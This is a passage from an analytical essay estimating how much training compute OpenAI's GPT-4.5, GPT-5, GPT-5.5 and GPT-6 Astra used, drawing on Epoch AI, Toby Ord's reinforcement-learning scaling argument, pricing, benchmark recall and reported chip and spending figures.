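Outside estimates give some support to the GPT-4.5 team's remark that data had become the limit. By one estimate, the indexed web contains about 30 times as many tokens as a GPT-4-sized run uses, but most of that text is low quality. Epoch AI notes that there is not enough text for a pretraining run many orders of magnitude larger than Grok 4's. Reinforcement learning partly avoids the problem because the model produces its own training text by attempting tasks.

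A lack of text is a good reason not to pretrain a model ten times larger than GPT-4.5. It doesn't explain why OpenAI would pretrain a model smaller than GPT-4.5, because the company could have reused the text it had already collected.

Chips were also scarce. Josh You told Transformer that a run of 1e27 FLOP would have taken at least 200,000 of OpenAI's roughly 500,000 GPUs. By one estimate, 44% of OpenAI's compute went to serving users. That left about 280,000 GPUs for everything else, and the run would have occupied about 70% of them for months. Josh You also considered it unrealistic to keep increasing training compute a hundredfold every two years, because capacity would have to grow tenfold each year.

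But OpenAI had already found the chips for GPT-4.5 in 2024, when it had fewer of them, and by 2025 it could have repeated a run of that size with a smaller share of its stock. A shortage therefore explains a run smaller than GPT-4.5's only if OpenAI had a better use for the chips. According to Epoch, that use was post-training experiments, which a small model made fast enough to finish by the summer.

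### How well reinforcement learning scales

Toby Ord, the philosopher who had questioned the "not a frontier model" label, thinks the gains from reinforcement learning were cheap only because OpenAI started from almost nothing. Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, compared two charts that OpenAI had published with o1. Both give AIME scores, one against the compute used for reinforcement learning and the other against the compute used to answer. The argument goes as follows:

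1. Using 100 times as much compute to answer raised the score from about 20% to 80%.
2. Using 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%, a slope roughly half as steep.
3. At half the slope, going from 20% to 80% takes twice as many orders of magnitude, or 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning.
4. Earlier research suggests that a model needs about 1,000 times the compute when answering to match the effect of 100 times the training compute.
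5. Doubling the orders of magnitude again, a gain the size of a whole GPT number would take 1,000,000 times as much reinforcement learning.

Two later comparisons fit the pattern. o1 needed about three times as many tokens as o3 to reach the same score, and o3 needed about three times as many as GPT-5. o3 had ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, and Ord infers another tenfold increase for GPT-5.

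The figure of 10,000 is rounded up. A rise from 33% to 66% is 16.5 points for each tenfold increase in compute, and at that rate a 60-point gain takes about 4,000 times as much compute. OpenAI's later chart for o3 goes from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in compute, which implies about 7,000 times as much for the same gain. Neither estimate changes the argument much. Ord finds the poor returns unsurprising, because reinforcement learning gives the model less than a ten-thousandth as much information per operation as predicting text does.

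Ord still thinks the first increases in reinforcement learning were well worth the extra compute. If o3's tenfold increase took total training compute from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pretraining compute, OpenAI used less than 10% more training compute to get an improvement that would otherwise have tripled the cost of every answer. This advantage ends once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining. A chart that xAI showed at the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that xAI had reached that point, although the chart had no numbers. From there, ten times as much reinforcement learning makes the whole run (1 + 10) / 2 = 5.5 times as large.

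Ord became slightly more optimistic within weeks. In his original October 2025 essay, *How Well Does RL Scale?*, he expected one more jump in reasoning ability after GPT-5, from another tenfold increase. The November paper allows for "another jump or two", from a factor of 10 or 100.

These figures conflict with Epoch's claim that tripling post-training helps at least as much as tripling pretraining. On Ord's numbers, reinforcement learning needs three times as many orders of magnitude as pretraining for the same gain, so matching a tripling of pretraining takes 3³ = 27 times as much reinforcement learning. In Epoch's illustration, that would raise post-training spending from $2 million to $54 million. The extra $52 million is still far less than the $400 million it would cost to triple GPT-4.5's pretraining. For the smaller model, however, more pretraining would be cheaper, because tripling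 the $20 million spent on it would add only $40 million. By Ord's argument, OpenAI's first steps into reinforcement learning still look sensible, but the advantage ended much sooner than Epoch's figures suggest.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts part of Ord's case. It agrees that reinforcement learning helps mainly by letting models make good use of longer answers. For tasks that a model can already solve, it also agrees that spending more compute on the answer is often more efficient than training further. But it considers the evidence on slopes thin, since Ord read them from a few points on charts whose axes OpenAI had left without numbers. (Ord's November paper adds a labelled version of the o1 charts, which confirms that both axes cover a factor of 100.)

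Better training methods can also raise the gain from each tenfold increase in compute. Epoch AI cites an experiment in which an improved algorithm, Scaled RL, gained more than twice as much per tenfold increase as the common method GRPO, although at a far smaller scale than o1 or o3. OpenAI had little reason to make reinforcement learning more efficient while it was a small part of training costs, so it may have improved its methods considerably since then. If its gain per tenfold increase has doubled, an improvement the size of a whole GPT number would take 1,000 times as much reinforcement learning instead of 1,000,000.

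The two sides also disagree about whether long answers will stay expensive. Ord treats the expense as permanent, because a developer pays it again for every answer. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve 27% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to match that score. Its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, a rate of fivefold a year. Benchmarks may overstate the decline, because small models trained to imitate large ones do better on them than in ordinary use.

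## How much compute GPT-5 used

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 as a group of models. As OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains, a router reads each request in ChatGPT and chooses a model to answer it. Most questions go to a fast model called gpt-5-main and harder ones to a reasoning model called gpt-5-thinking. Smaller versions take over once a user reaches the usage limit. OpenAI paired each model with an older one:

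| GPT-5 model | Successor to |
|---|---|
| gpt-5-main | GPT-4o |
| gpt-5-main-mini | GPT-4o mini |
| gpt-5-thinking | o3 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | GPT-4.1 nano |
| gpt-5-thinking-pro | o3 Pro |

GPT-4.5 isn't in the list of predecessors. The estimate of 5e25 FLOP probably refers to gpt-5-thinking, because it includes a lot of reinforcement learning and starts from the price OpenAI charges developers, who get the thinking model. The pro version is the same model running several attempts in parallel, so it needed no separate training. OpenAI has not disclosed whether gpt-5-main and gpt-5-thinking share a pretrained model. The mini and nano models probably add little, since Epoch AI estimated that training the older GPT-4o mini took only 1e24 to 1e25 FLOP.

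### Epoch AI's estimate

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated GPT-5's compute by counting operations, with guesses in place of the numbers that OpenAI withheld. The calculation has three steps:

1. GPT-5's price and speed suggest about 100 billion active parameters.
2. OpenAI probably trained it on at least 30 trillion tokens, more than twice GPT-4's reported 13 trillion. That gives 6 × 100e9 × 30e12 = 1.8e25 FLOP. Allowing for more tokens raises the median for pretraining to 3e25, which corresponds to 50 trillion.
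3. Reinforcement learning took somewhere between 10% and 200% as much compute as pretraining, or 3e24 to 6e25 FLOP.

If pretraining used 3e25 FLOP, the total is between 3.3e25 and 9e25 FLOP. Epoch's central estimate is about 5e25, and it thought the total was probably below 1e26. With the low estimates for both steps, 30 trillion tokens and reinforcement learning at 10% of pretraining compute, the total would be 2.0e25, the same as GPT-4's.

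In the central estimate, reinforcement learning used about 2e25 FLOP, two-thirds as much as pretraining. At 10 FLOP per active parameter per token, that is enough for 20 trillion tokens of attempts. If each attempt ran to 10,000 tokens and the model tried each task 10,000 times, OpenAI would have needed about 200,000 tasks. That seems feasible for a company that had spent a year collecting them, although both 10,000 figures are only illustrative.

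The wide range for reinforcement learning is also reasonable. Based on rough numbers from DeepSeek-R1, o3's reinforcement learning used about 16% as much compute as GPT-4o's training, and Ord inferred another tenfold increase for GPT-5. That would bring it to about 160%, near the top of Epoch's range.

Reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently than pretraining, so its share of the cost is larger than its share of the FLOP. Pretraining with 3e25 FLOP takes 24 million H100-hours at 35% utilization. Reinforcement learning with the other 2e25 FLOP takes 45 million H100-hours at 12.5% utilization, the middle of Epoch's assumed range. Together they would cost about $140 million at $2 an hour, roughly a third of the central estimate of $390 million for GPT-4.5. If reinforcement learning used twice as much compute as pretraining, the cost would reach about $320 million, though the total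 FLOP would still be less than half of GPT-4.5's.

### How the result moves with its inputs

The whole estimate comes down to one formula:

training compute = 6 × active parameters × tokens × (1 + reinforcement-learning share)

The table changes one input at a time from the central case.

| Case | Active parameters | Tokens | RL share | Total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central | 100 billion | 50 trillion | 67% | 5e25 |
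| Half the parameters | 50 billion | 50 trillion | 67% | 2.5e25 |
| Twice the parameters | 200 billion | 50 trillion | 67% | 1e26 |
| Twice the tokens | 100 billion | 100 trillion | 67% | 1e26 |
| Twice the RL share | 100 billion | 50 trillion | 133% | 7e25 |
| All three doubled | 200 billion | 100 trillion | 133% | 2.8e26 |

The row for twice the tokens assumes that reinforcement learning compute grows along with pretraining compute. It doesn't have to, because the number of attempts doesn't depend on how much text the model was pretrained on. If reinforcement learning stays at 2e25 FLOP, doubling the tokens gives a total of 8e25 FLOP.

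To match GPT-4.5's 2e26 FLOP, GPT-5 would have needed four times the central total. Any one of these would be enough:

- 400 billion active parameters
- 200 trillion tokens
- Reinforcement learning at 5.7 times the pretraining compute
- 200 billion active parameters and 100 trillion tokens together

The last combination is the least implausible because each input is off by only a factor of two. If GPT-4.5 used only 1e26 FLOP, the bottom of its plausible range, a single doubling would close the gap.

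### How many active parameters

The number of active parameters is the weakest input, because prices and speed are weaker evidence of it than they seem. GPT-5 costs $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, compared with $30 and $60 for GPT-4 at launch. If price were proportional to active parameters, GPT-4's reported 280 billion would imply between 12 and 47 billion for GPT-5. But by 2025 OpenAI had more competitors and chips faster than the A100, both of which lower the price of a model of any given size, so the true number is probably higher.

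A price from the same period is a better yardstick. DeepInfra, a company that runs openly available models for paying customers, charged $0.40 per million input tokens for Qwen 3 Coder, which has 35 billion active parameters. At the same price per parameter, GPT-5 would have:

35 billion × 1.25 / 0.40 ≈ 109 billion active parameters

This is close to Epoch's figure, but it assumes that OpenAI and DeepInfra have similar markups. The arithmetic for a million Qwen input tokens takes about 70 seconds on an H100 and costs about 4 cents, a tenth of the price, so the two markups could differ a lot.

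Costs also put only a loose ceiling on the model's size. OpenAI sells GPT-5 input at about $0.62 per million tokens to customers who can wait for their answers. A model with 1 trillion active parameters performs 2e18 FLOP to read a million tokens. A GB200, the chip in NVIDIA's 72-chip racks, does that in about 11 minutes at 60% of its peak FP8 speed. One forecaster estimated that owning and running such a chip costs about $3.20 an hour, so reading a million tokens would cost $0.59. OpenAI could have sold a model of this size, ten times Epoch's guess, without losing money on input, but it would have had almost no margin and needed chips that were still scarce. Cloud companies rented comparable chips at $11 to $16 an hour.

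GPT-5's speed is ambiguous evidence of its size for a similar reason. A large model split across several older servers generates text slowly, but a single 72-chip rack can hold the whole model, so a large GPT-5 could have been fast on the new hardware. Some of the apparent speed also comes from shorter outputs. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 with thinking outperformed o3 while using 50 to 80% fewer output tokens.

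One analyst estimated GPT-5's size from gpt-oss-120b, a model with 5.1 billion active parameters that OpenAI released openly in the same month as GPT-5. He assumed that OpenAI would not give away a model that was better value than the ones it sells. Judging from benchmark scores that gpt-oss-120b matches or falls slightly below GPT-5 mini, he scaled up by the price difference to get 4 to 40 billion active parameters for the full GPT-5. He described the result as very speculative. At 50 trillion tokens, even 40 billion active parameters would lower the pretraining estimate to 1.2e25 FLOP, well below GPT-4's total.

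What GPT-5 knows is more direct evidence that it is smaller than GPT-4.5, since larger models remember more rare facts. On SimpleQA, the test of short factual questions, OpenAI measured these scores without web access:

- gpt-5-thinking got 55% right, against 54% for o3.
- gpt-5-main got 46% right, against 44% for GPT-4o.
- gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% and gpt-5-thinking-nano 11%.

GPT-4.5 had scored 62.5%, over 16 points higher than gpt-5-main, which also answers without a separate reasoning stage. The scores OpenAI reports vary somewhat even for the same model, but GPT-4o's differed by only about 6 points, from 38.2% in February to 44% in August, after an update. The steep fall from the thinking model to nano also suggests that scores on the test track model size. These scores make it unlikely that GPT-5 has anything near GPT-4.5's number of parameters, although they aren't enough to tell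 50 billion active parameters from 200 billion.

### The case for a much more expensive run

The forecaster who put GPT-4.5 at 3e26 FLOP agreed that GPT-5 was probably a small model, but thought it could still have taken a lot of compute to train. OpenAI could have trained it on far more text than is ideal for its size, as it reportedly did with GPT-4o. A company with hundreds of millions of users may find the lower running costs worth the extra training.

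He sketched a GPT-5 with about 2 trillion parameters in total, 260 billion of them active. On his assumption of 120 tokens per active parameter, the ideal amount of text would be 31 trillion tokens. Training on ten times that would take:

6 × 260e9 × 310e12 = 4.8e26 FLOP

In FP8 at 40% utilization, this would take roughly 175 million H100-hours, or a little over two months on 100,000 chips. He then assumed that OpenAI used the same amount of chip time for reinforcement learning, which would add about a quarter as many operations as pretraining. The total would be about 6e26 FLOP, three times the central estimate for GPT-4.5. It would take 350 million H100-hours, which would cost $700 million to $1 billion at $2 to $3 an hour.

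The known dates don't rule this out. GPT-5's knowledge cutoff is October 2024, and METR had access to the model four weeks before release, so OpenAI had up to about eight months between finishing the data and finishing the model. The two stages would have taken about five months.

The difficulty is finding enough text, and he himself called 300 trillion tokens unlikely. As a precedent he cited gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI said took 2.1 million H100-hours to train. Because that model has so few active parameters, that much chip time at 40% utilization would be enough to train on nearly 200 trillion tokens in FP8, or 100 trillion in BF16. He thought such totals would be possible if the model trained on the same text up to five times.

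The precedent is weaker evidence than it appears, because models with few active parameters tend to use chips poorly. EngGPT2's pretraining ran at a measured 21% utilization. At that rate, 2.1 million H100-hours in BF16 would be enough to pretrain on about 51 trillion tokens, or 26 trillion if half of the hours went to post-training. OpenAI did not break the hours down, so its disclosure is consistent with anything from about 25 to 200 trillion tokens.

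Epoch's estimate already allows for a lot of extra text. By the rule of 120 tokens per active parameter, a model with 100 billion active parameters would ideally train on 12 trillion tokens, and Epoch's median implies 50 trillion, about four times as many. At ten times the ideal amount, pretraining would use 120 trillion tokens and 7.2e25 FLOP. With the same share of reinforcement learning, the total would be 1.2e26 FLOP, still below GPT-4.5. GPT-5 exceeds GPT-4.5 in the high-compute scenario only because the model there is also 2.6 times the size that Epoch guessed.

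Another participant in the debate asked where the roughly $8 billion OpenAI spent on training compute while developing GPT-5 had gone if the final run was cheap. The best explanation is that most of it went to experiments. Josh You told Transformer that AI companies were "throwing a lot of total compute at experiments" to find the training recipes that work best. The large budget therefore doesn't favor the $1 billion scenario over the $140 million one.

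The forecaster is right that a small model can still have a large training run, and his argument is a good reason not to rule out a total above 1e26 FLOP. But his own total depends on a token count for which there is no good evidence, and Epoch's central estimate fits the known facts without assuming that count.

### Whether GPT-5 reused an older pretrained model

Instead of pretraining GPT-5 from scratch, OpenAI may have continued training an existing model on newer text and then applied reinforcement learning. Patel, Xie and Nishball wrote in *TPUv7* (November 2025) that OpenAI had not completed a successful full-scale pretraining run for a widely deployed new frontier model since GPT-4o. GPT-5 could still have been pretrained from scratch, because the claim covers only "full-scale" runs for "widely deployed" models. A new run of 3e25 FLOP, for example, might not count as full-scale in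 a comparison of OpenAI with Google.

The Next Web's spring 2026 headline *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5* also implies that every OpenAI model between those two, including GPT-5, was built at least partly on an earlier one. The SimpleQA scores of gpt-5-main and GPT-4o are nearly identical, as one would expect if the models shared a base, though two separate models of similar size could also score alike.

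GPT-5's knowledge cutoff is a year later than GPT-4o's. That doesn't settle whether OpenAI pretrained GPT-5 from scratch, because it could have added the newer text to an existing model in a short further stage of pretraining.

If the base was GPT-4o, the estimate hardly changes, because Epoch AI counts the compute of a pretrained base toward the total of any model built from it in its database. Epoch AI lists GPT-4o at 3.8e25 FLOP, and adding 2e25 of reinforcement learning gives 5.8e25, plus whatever the pretraining on newer text took. OpenAI would have performed only the reinforcement learning and the extra pretraining in 2025, perhaps 2e25 to 3e25 FLOP, because it had already done the rest for GPT-4o.

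The headline is also compatible with GPT-5 being built on GPT-4.5. GPT-5 would then have used more compute than GPT-4.5, because its total would include all of GPT-4.5's plus the reinforcement learning. The forecaster thought a GPT-4.5 base improbable. Reinforcement learning on such a large model required the 72-chip racks, which became available in quantity only around May 2025, when GPT-5 was probably within two months of completion. GPT-5's much weaker recall of facts is stronger evidence against that base, since reasoning training would not normally cause a model to lose a quarter of its factual knowledge.

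### Text written by other models

OpenAI could also have used GPT-4.5 to write or filter training text for GPT-5, without building on its parameters. Epoch AI suggests this as a plausible way to train smaller models, but OpenAI has not confirmed doing so for GPT-5. The GPT-5 system card mentions public web data, data from partners, and material that users, human trainers and researchers "provide or generate". This description leaves open whether the training data included text written by models.

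Three ways of counting give very different totals:

| What counts toward GPT-5 | Total (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Only GPT-5's own training | 5e25 |
| Also the compute GPT-4.5 used to write the text | 5.8e25 |
| Also all of GPT-4.5's training | 2.5e26 |

The middle row assumes that GPT-4.5 generated 5 trillion tokens and has 830 billion active parameters, the forecaster's estimate. Generating a token takes 2 FLOP per active parameter, so generating all 5 trillion takes 2 × 830e9 × 5e12 = 8.3e24 FLOP. If GPT-4.5 had generated all 50 trillion tokens, that alone would have taken 8.3e25 FLOP, more than GPT-5's own training.

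Counting all of GPT-4.5's training compute toward GPT-5 makes the comparison between them uninformative, because a model that learned from another could never have a lower total than its teacher. It also counts the same operations again for each model the teacher helps train. GPT-4.5 learned from data produced by smaller models, so its total would have to rise too. The first two rows are therefore the better measures of the compute used to make GPT-5.

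The broader count instead estimates how much compute a competitor would need to produce GPT-5 from nothing. If GPT-5's quality depends on text that only a much larger model could write, a competitor without such a model could not reproduce GPT-5 with 5e25 FLOP. Dario Amodei evidently thought the distinction mattered, because when he gave the cost of Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a few tens of millions of dollars, he added that its training had not involved any larger or more expensive model. OpenAI has made no such statement about GPT-5.

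### Less pretraining and less compute in total

The claim that GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5 is the better supported of the two. GPT-4.5's run was almost all pretraining, so the central estimate for its pretraining is 2e26 FLOP, nearly seven times GPT-5's 3e25. A small model, weak factual recall and reports of a reused base model are all consistent with the claim. It would be false only if OpenAI trained GPT-5 on an extraordinary amount of text or built it on GPT-4.5.

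The gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 narrows to four times for total compute, but this estimate depends on how much compute GPT-5's reinforcement learning used, which nobody outside OpenAI has measured. If pretraining used 3e25 FLOP, GPT-5 would have needed 1.7e26 FLOP of reinforcement learning to match GPT-4.5. At 12.5% utilization, that is about 380 million H100-hours, or more than five months on 100,000 chips. OpenAI had access to enough chips through Microsoft's cloud, where it trained GPT-5, but it was probably short of time and good training tasks.

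A rough calculation gives a probability of about 97% that GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, and about 91% that it used less in total. It assumes an 80% chance that the GPT-4.5 estimate is right within a factor of two and the same chance that the GPT-5 estimates are right within a factor of three, with errors that are independent and symmetrical on a logarithmic scale. These ranges are judgments, and both probabilities would be lower for a reader who takes the 300-trillion-token scenario seriously. Epoch AI's wording, that GPT-4.5 "very likely" used more, is about as strong as the evidence allows.

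## Research compute and the models after GPT-5, to December 2026

OpenAI used a smaller final training run for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, but its total spending on building models grew. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024 and, based on projections, about $9 billion in 2025. About a tenth of the 2024 spending went to the final training runs of released models.

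### Where the spending figures come from

The $5 billion combines two items that The Information and The New York Times reported. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute in 2024 and booked $1 billion as research compute amortized over "multiple years". Amortization spreads a cost over several years, so the $1 billion is one year's share of the full cost. Epoch assumed a two-year schedule, which makes the full cost $2 billion and the total $5 billion. A four-year schedule would make the total $7 billion, still below the projection for 2025.

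OpenAI showed these figures to investors in September 2024, so those for the last quarter are forecasts. Epoch checked the total against OpenAI's 2024 revenue of about $3.7 billion. The company was losing a lot of money, so it must have spent well over $4 billion, which is consistent with a compute bill of around $6 billion, including the cost of serving users.

The $9 billion figure for 2025 is less well supported, because it rests entirely on The Information's projections, but later reporting suggests a similar amount. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives OpenAI's cloud bill as $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. Epoch thinks the company split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between research and serving users, which would put research at about $8 billion.

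At the central estimate of $140 million, GPT-5's final run would have been less than 2% of OpenAI's research compute in 2025.

### Final runs at other companies

Epoch estimated that OpenAI spent about $500 million on the final training runs of the models it released or announced from the second quarter of 2024 to the first quarter of 2025. GPT-4.5 probably accounts for most of that. The estimate covers one company in one year, which may not be typical, and developers rarely disclose how they divide their compute.

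Two Chinese AI companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, had to disclose their research compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong Stock Exchange in January 2026, which allows a comparison with OpenAI. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated the cost of the two companies' final training runs by converting each model's FLOP into dollars at a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. They matched each company's spending to the models it released one quarter later, since a developer pays for training before the release.

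| Company | Period of spending | Research compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which Denain and Wu estimate cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to about 12%, but that figure is too low because the total still includes whatever MiniMax spent on Hailuo experiments. Z.ai's total leaves out hardware the company owns, so its true share is probably a little lower than 12.3%.

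All three percentages are shares of spending. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, so final runs probably make up a larger share of the FLOP than of the dollars.

Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to spend a larger share on final runs, because they can copy what already works. MiniMax fits that expectation, but Z.ai doesn't. With three companies and wide error bars, the table supports only the general finding that experiments cost more than final runs. It can't be used to estimate the size of one model from a company's budget. Applying OpenAI's 2024 share to 2025 would give $900 million for final runs, more than six times the central estimate for GPT-5, but OpenAI also trained several other models that year.

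### OpenAI's growing stock of chips

The number of chips OpenAI could use grew even faster than its spending. OpenAI has disclosed the electrical power of the data centers it rents, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts those figures into H100-equivalents, which compare chips by their peak FP8 speed.

| End of year | Power | Estimated H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
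| 2023 | 0.2 GW | 103,000 |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | 386,000 |
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | 1,743,000 |

To convert power to H100-equivalents, Epoch assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix of NVIDIA's sales, with a delay for installation. Its 90% interval for the end of 2025 is 1.25 to 2.19 million H100-equivalents. The main uncertainty is whether OpenAI's power figures count only computing equipment or also cooling and other overhead. Epoch gives a 10% chance that they include the overhead, in which case OpenAI had just over a million H100-equivalents.

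Epoch also estimated the stock from OpenAI's cloud spending and rental prices. That method gives 506,000 for the end of 2024, about a third more than the estimate from power, and 1.64 million for the end of 2025, very close to the estimate from power. Both methods probably leave out the chips that Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models in its own products, which could add as much as 25%.

GPT-5's final training run would have taken about 70 million H100-hours at the central estimate. All the compute OpenAI had at the end of 2025 could have done that in about 40 hours.

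Greg Brockman testified that OpenAI would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple what it spent in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

### Epoch AI's prediction about GPT-6

In September 2025, Epoch AI predicted that OpenAI's next flagship model, which it called "GPT-6", would take much more training compute than GPT-5 and probably more than GPT-4.5.

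The main reason was that OpenAI could not keep scaling up post-training without also increasing the total compute of its training runs. If post-training compute grew tenfold every four months, it would soon make up most of the run. Epoch thought that growth at that pace could not last much more than a year, after which final runs would have to grow again. On the central estimate, GPT-5 was already near this point. It used about 2e25 FLOP for reinforcement learning, so another tenfold increase would take 2e26 FLOP, as much as all of GPT-4.5's training.

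Epoch also expected chips to be plentiful. Companies had kept building data centers while their final training runs stayed small, and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, part of its Stargate building program, was opening in phases.

Epoch hedged the prediction, warning that shortages of good text and of reinforcement learning tasks might be harder to overcome than it thought. It also said the comparison could become unclear if a large model wrote the training data for a smaller one, and it expected the return to the old growth trend to be brief.

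### The GPT-5 updates and GPT-5.5

OpenAI released several updates to GPT-5, including GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and GPT-5.4 in March 2026, and then GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026. It did not publish training compute for any of them. In November 2026 it published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, which gives a measure of how good these models' pretraining was.

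The measure is log-perplexity, also called loss. As Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, it is calculated by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next in a text, then averaging the results. OpenAI measured it on code from its internal codebase, which it kept out of training. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A loss of 0.91 means the model typically gave the right next token a probability of about 40%, since e^-0.91 = 0.40.

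In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's pretraining loss data for 13 models since GPT-3.5. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. In the individual points listed in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, GPT-5.2 scored close to GPT-4, which is almost three years older, and GPT-5.5 scored close to GPT-4.5. Improvement resumed with GPT-5.3.

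These points are direct evidence of new pretraining. Log-perplexity is a property of the base model before any reinforcement learning, so GPT-5.3's lower loss means that OpenAI did more pretraining after GPT-5.2's base. It could have trained a new model or continued training the old one. The Next Web's description of GPT-5.5 as the first "fully retrained" base since GPT-4.5 is compatible with continued training. An outside reading of press leaks from late 2025 favors a new model. According to this reading, OpenAI already had a new pretraining method in GPT-5.2, fixed the method's problems in GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4, and then applied what it had learned to a bigger model that became GPT-5.5.

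It is tempting to convert the loss into compute, but GPT-5.2 shows why that doesn't work. At Epoch's rate of 3x a year for algorithmic gains, a developer in 2025 could have matched GPT-4's performance with about 1/27 of its compute, or 8e23 FLOP. GPT-5.2 surely used far more than that, since Epoch puts even GPT-4o at 3.8e25. There are at least three possible reasons for the mismatch:

- OpenAI probably kept GPT-5.2 small so that it would be cheap to run. Training a small model on far more text than is ideal lowers its loss only slowly.
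- OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the newer tokenizer packs more text into each token, each token is harder to predict, and newer models look worse than they are. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI did not correct for this.
- The test covers only code, so the share of code in the training data affects the result. A developer can lower the loss by adding code, without using more compute.

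GPT-5.5 could therefore have matched GPT-4.5's loss with much less compute than GPT-4.5 used, or with about as much. According to Mowshowitz, Toby Ord suspects that even the acceleration in 2026 could be a measurement artifact. Mowshowitz thinks this is possible but unlikely. Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to "long term research and compute investments" and less to AI doing the research. He does not say how much of it came from research and how much from compute.

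There is little other information about GPT-5.5. Natural 20's *I think the last two years have been surprisingly slow* (2026) identifies it as the model OpenAI code-named Spud. At the launch, Brockman described it as the result of two years of research and "a beginning point", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been "surprisingly slow"*. Pachocki told reporters there to expect "extremely significant improvements in the medium term". Both remarks are consistent with OpenAI having just started to scale up pretraining again, but neither includes a size.

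### Whether GPT-5.5 came from Abilene

On 12 March 2026, Altman told an audience in Washington that OpenAI was training what he thought would be the best model in the world "right now on the first site in Abilene". *GPT 6*, a running log of statements about GPT-6, quotes him and suggests that he meant that model. He could also have meant GPT-5.5, which came out only six weeks later.

Sources conflict on whether OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 (Spud) at Abilene. AutoKaam (2026), an unsigned website, claimed that OpenAI finished pretraining Spud there on 24 March. The claim deserves little weight, because the site also predicted that Spud would be called GPT-6 and launch in May or June. When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) called it OpenAI's first Stargate model, which would rule out Abilene for GPT-5.5. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Astra* (2026) makes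 the narrower claim that Astra was the first model OpenAI trained with more than 100,000 GPUs at the Texas site. Under that account, OpenAI could have trained GPT-5.5 there on fewer GPUs. This is a reasonable way to reconcile the accounts, since Abilene was opening in phases, but nobody has confirmed it.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI credited the model to "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment". OpenAI has not disclosed the model's size, according to Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models. Reports about the model's hardware are much more specific than anything available for GPT-5.

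Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities* reports that the model was trained on 100,000 of NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, the generation after the H100. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) adds that training lasted 90 to 120 days and cost $500 million to $1 billion. That cost is just the number of GPUs multiplied by the training time and an hourly price. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, 90 days cost $540 million, and at $3.50, 120 days cost $1.0 billion. Infobae gives no source for the length of the run, so it may be an assumption too.

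The reported figures are enough for a rough estimate in FLOP. Epoch rates a Blackwell GPU at about 2.5 times the speed of an H100, or 2.5e15 FLOP/s in BF16. At the 35% utilization used above for pretraining, the shortest reported run gives:

100,000 chips × 90 × 86,400 seconds × 2.5e15 FLOP/s × 0.35 = 6.8e26 FLOP

A 120-day run gives 9.1e26 FLOP. Reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently, but even at 12.5% utilization throughout, a 90-day run would give 2.4e26 FLOP, slightly more than the central estimate of 2e26 for GPT-4.5.

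The dates fit a run of about this length. Astra's knowledge cutoff is April 2026, and Wallstreetcn's *OpenAI最大预训练模型Doug曝光* reports that OpenAI postponed Astra's release on 8 August over safety concerns, so the model must have been largely complete by then. A run of 90 to 120 days that ended in early August would have started between early April and early May. Reinforcement learning may have taken part of that time, and OpenAI could have begun pretraining earlier and added newer text later, so the match is loose.

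Prices provide a separate, weaker check. OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for Astra, eight and five times GPT-5's prices. If price were proportional to active parameters, and GPT-5 had 100 billion of them as guessed, Astra would have 500 to 800 billion. Pretraining Astra on the same 50 trillion tokens would take 1.5e26 to 2.4e26 FLOP. But OpenAI can charge more for a model with few rivals, and the guess for GPT-5's size is based partly on its price.

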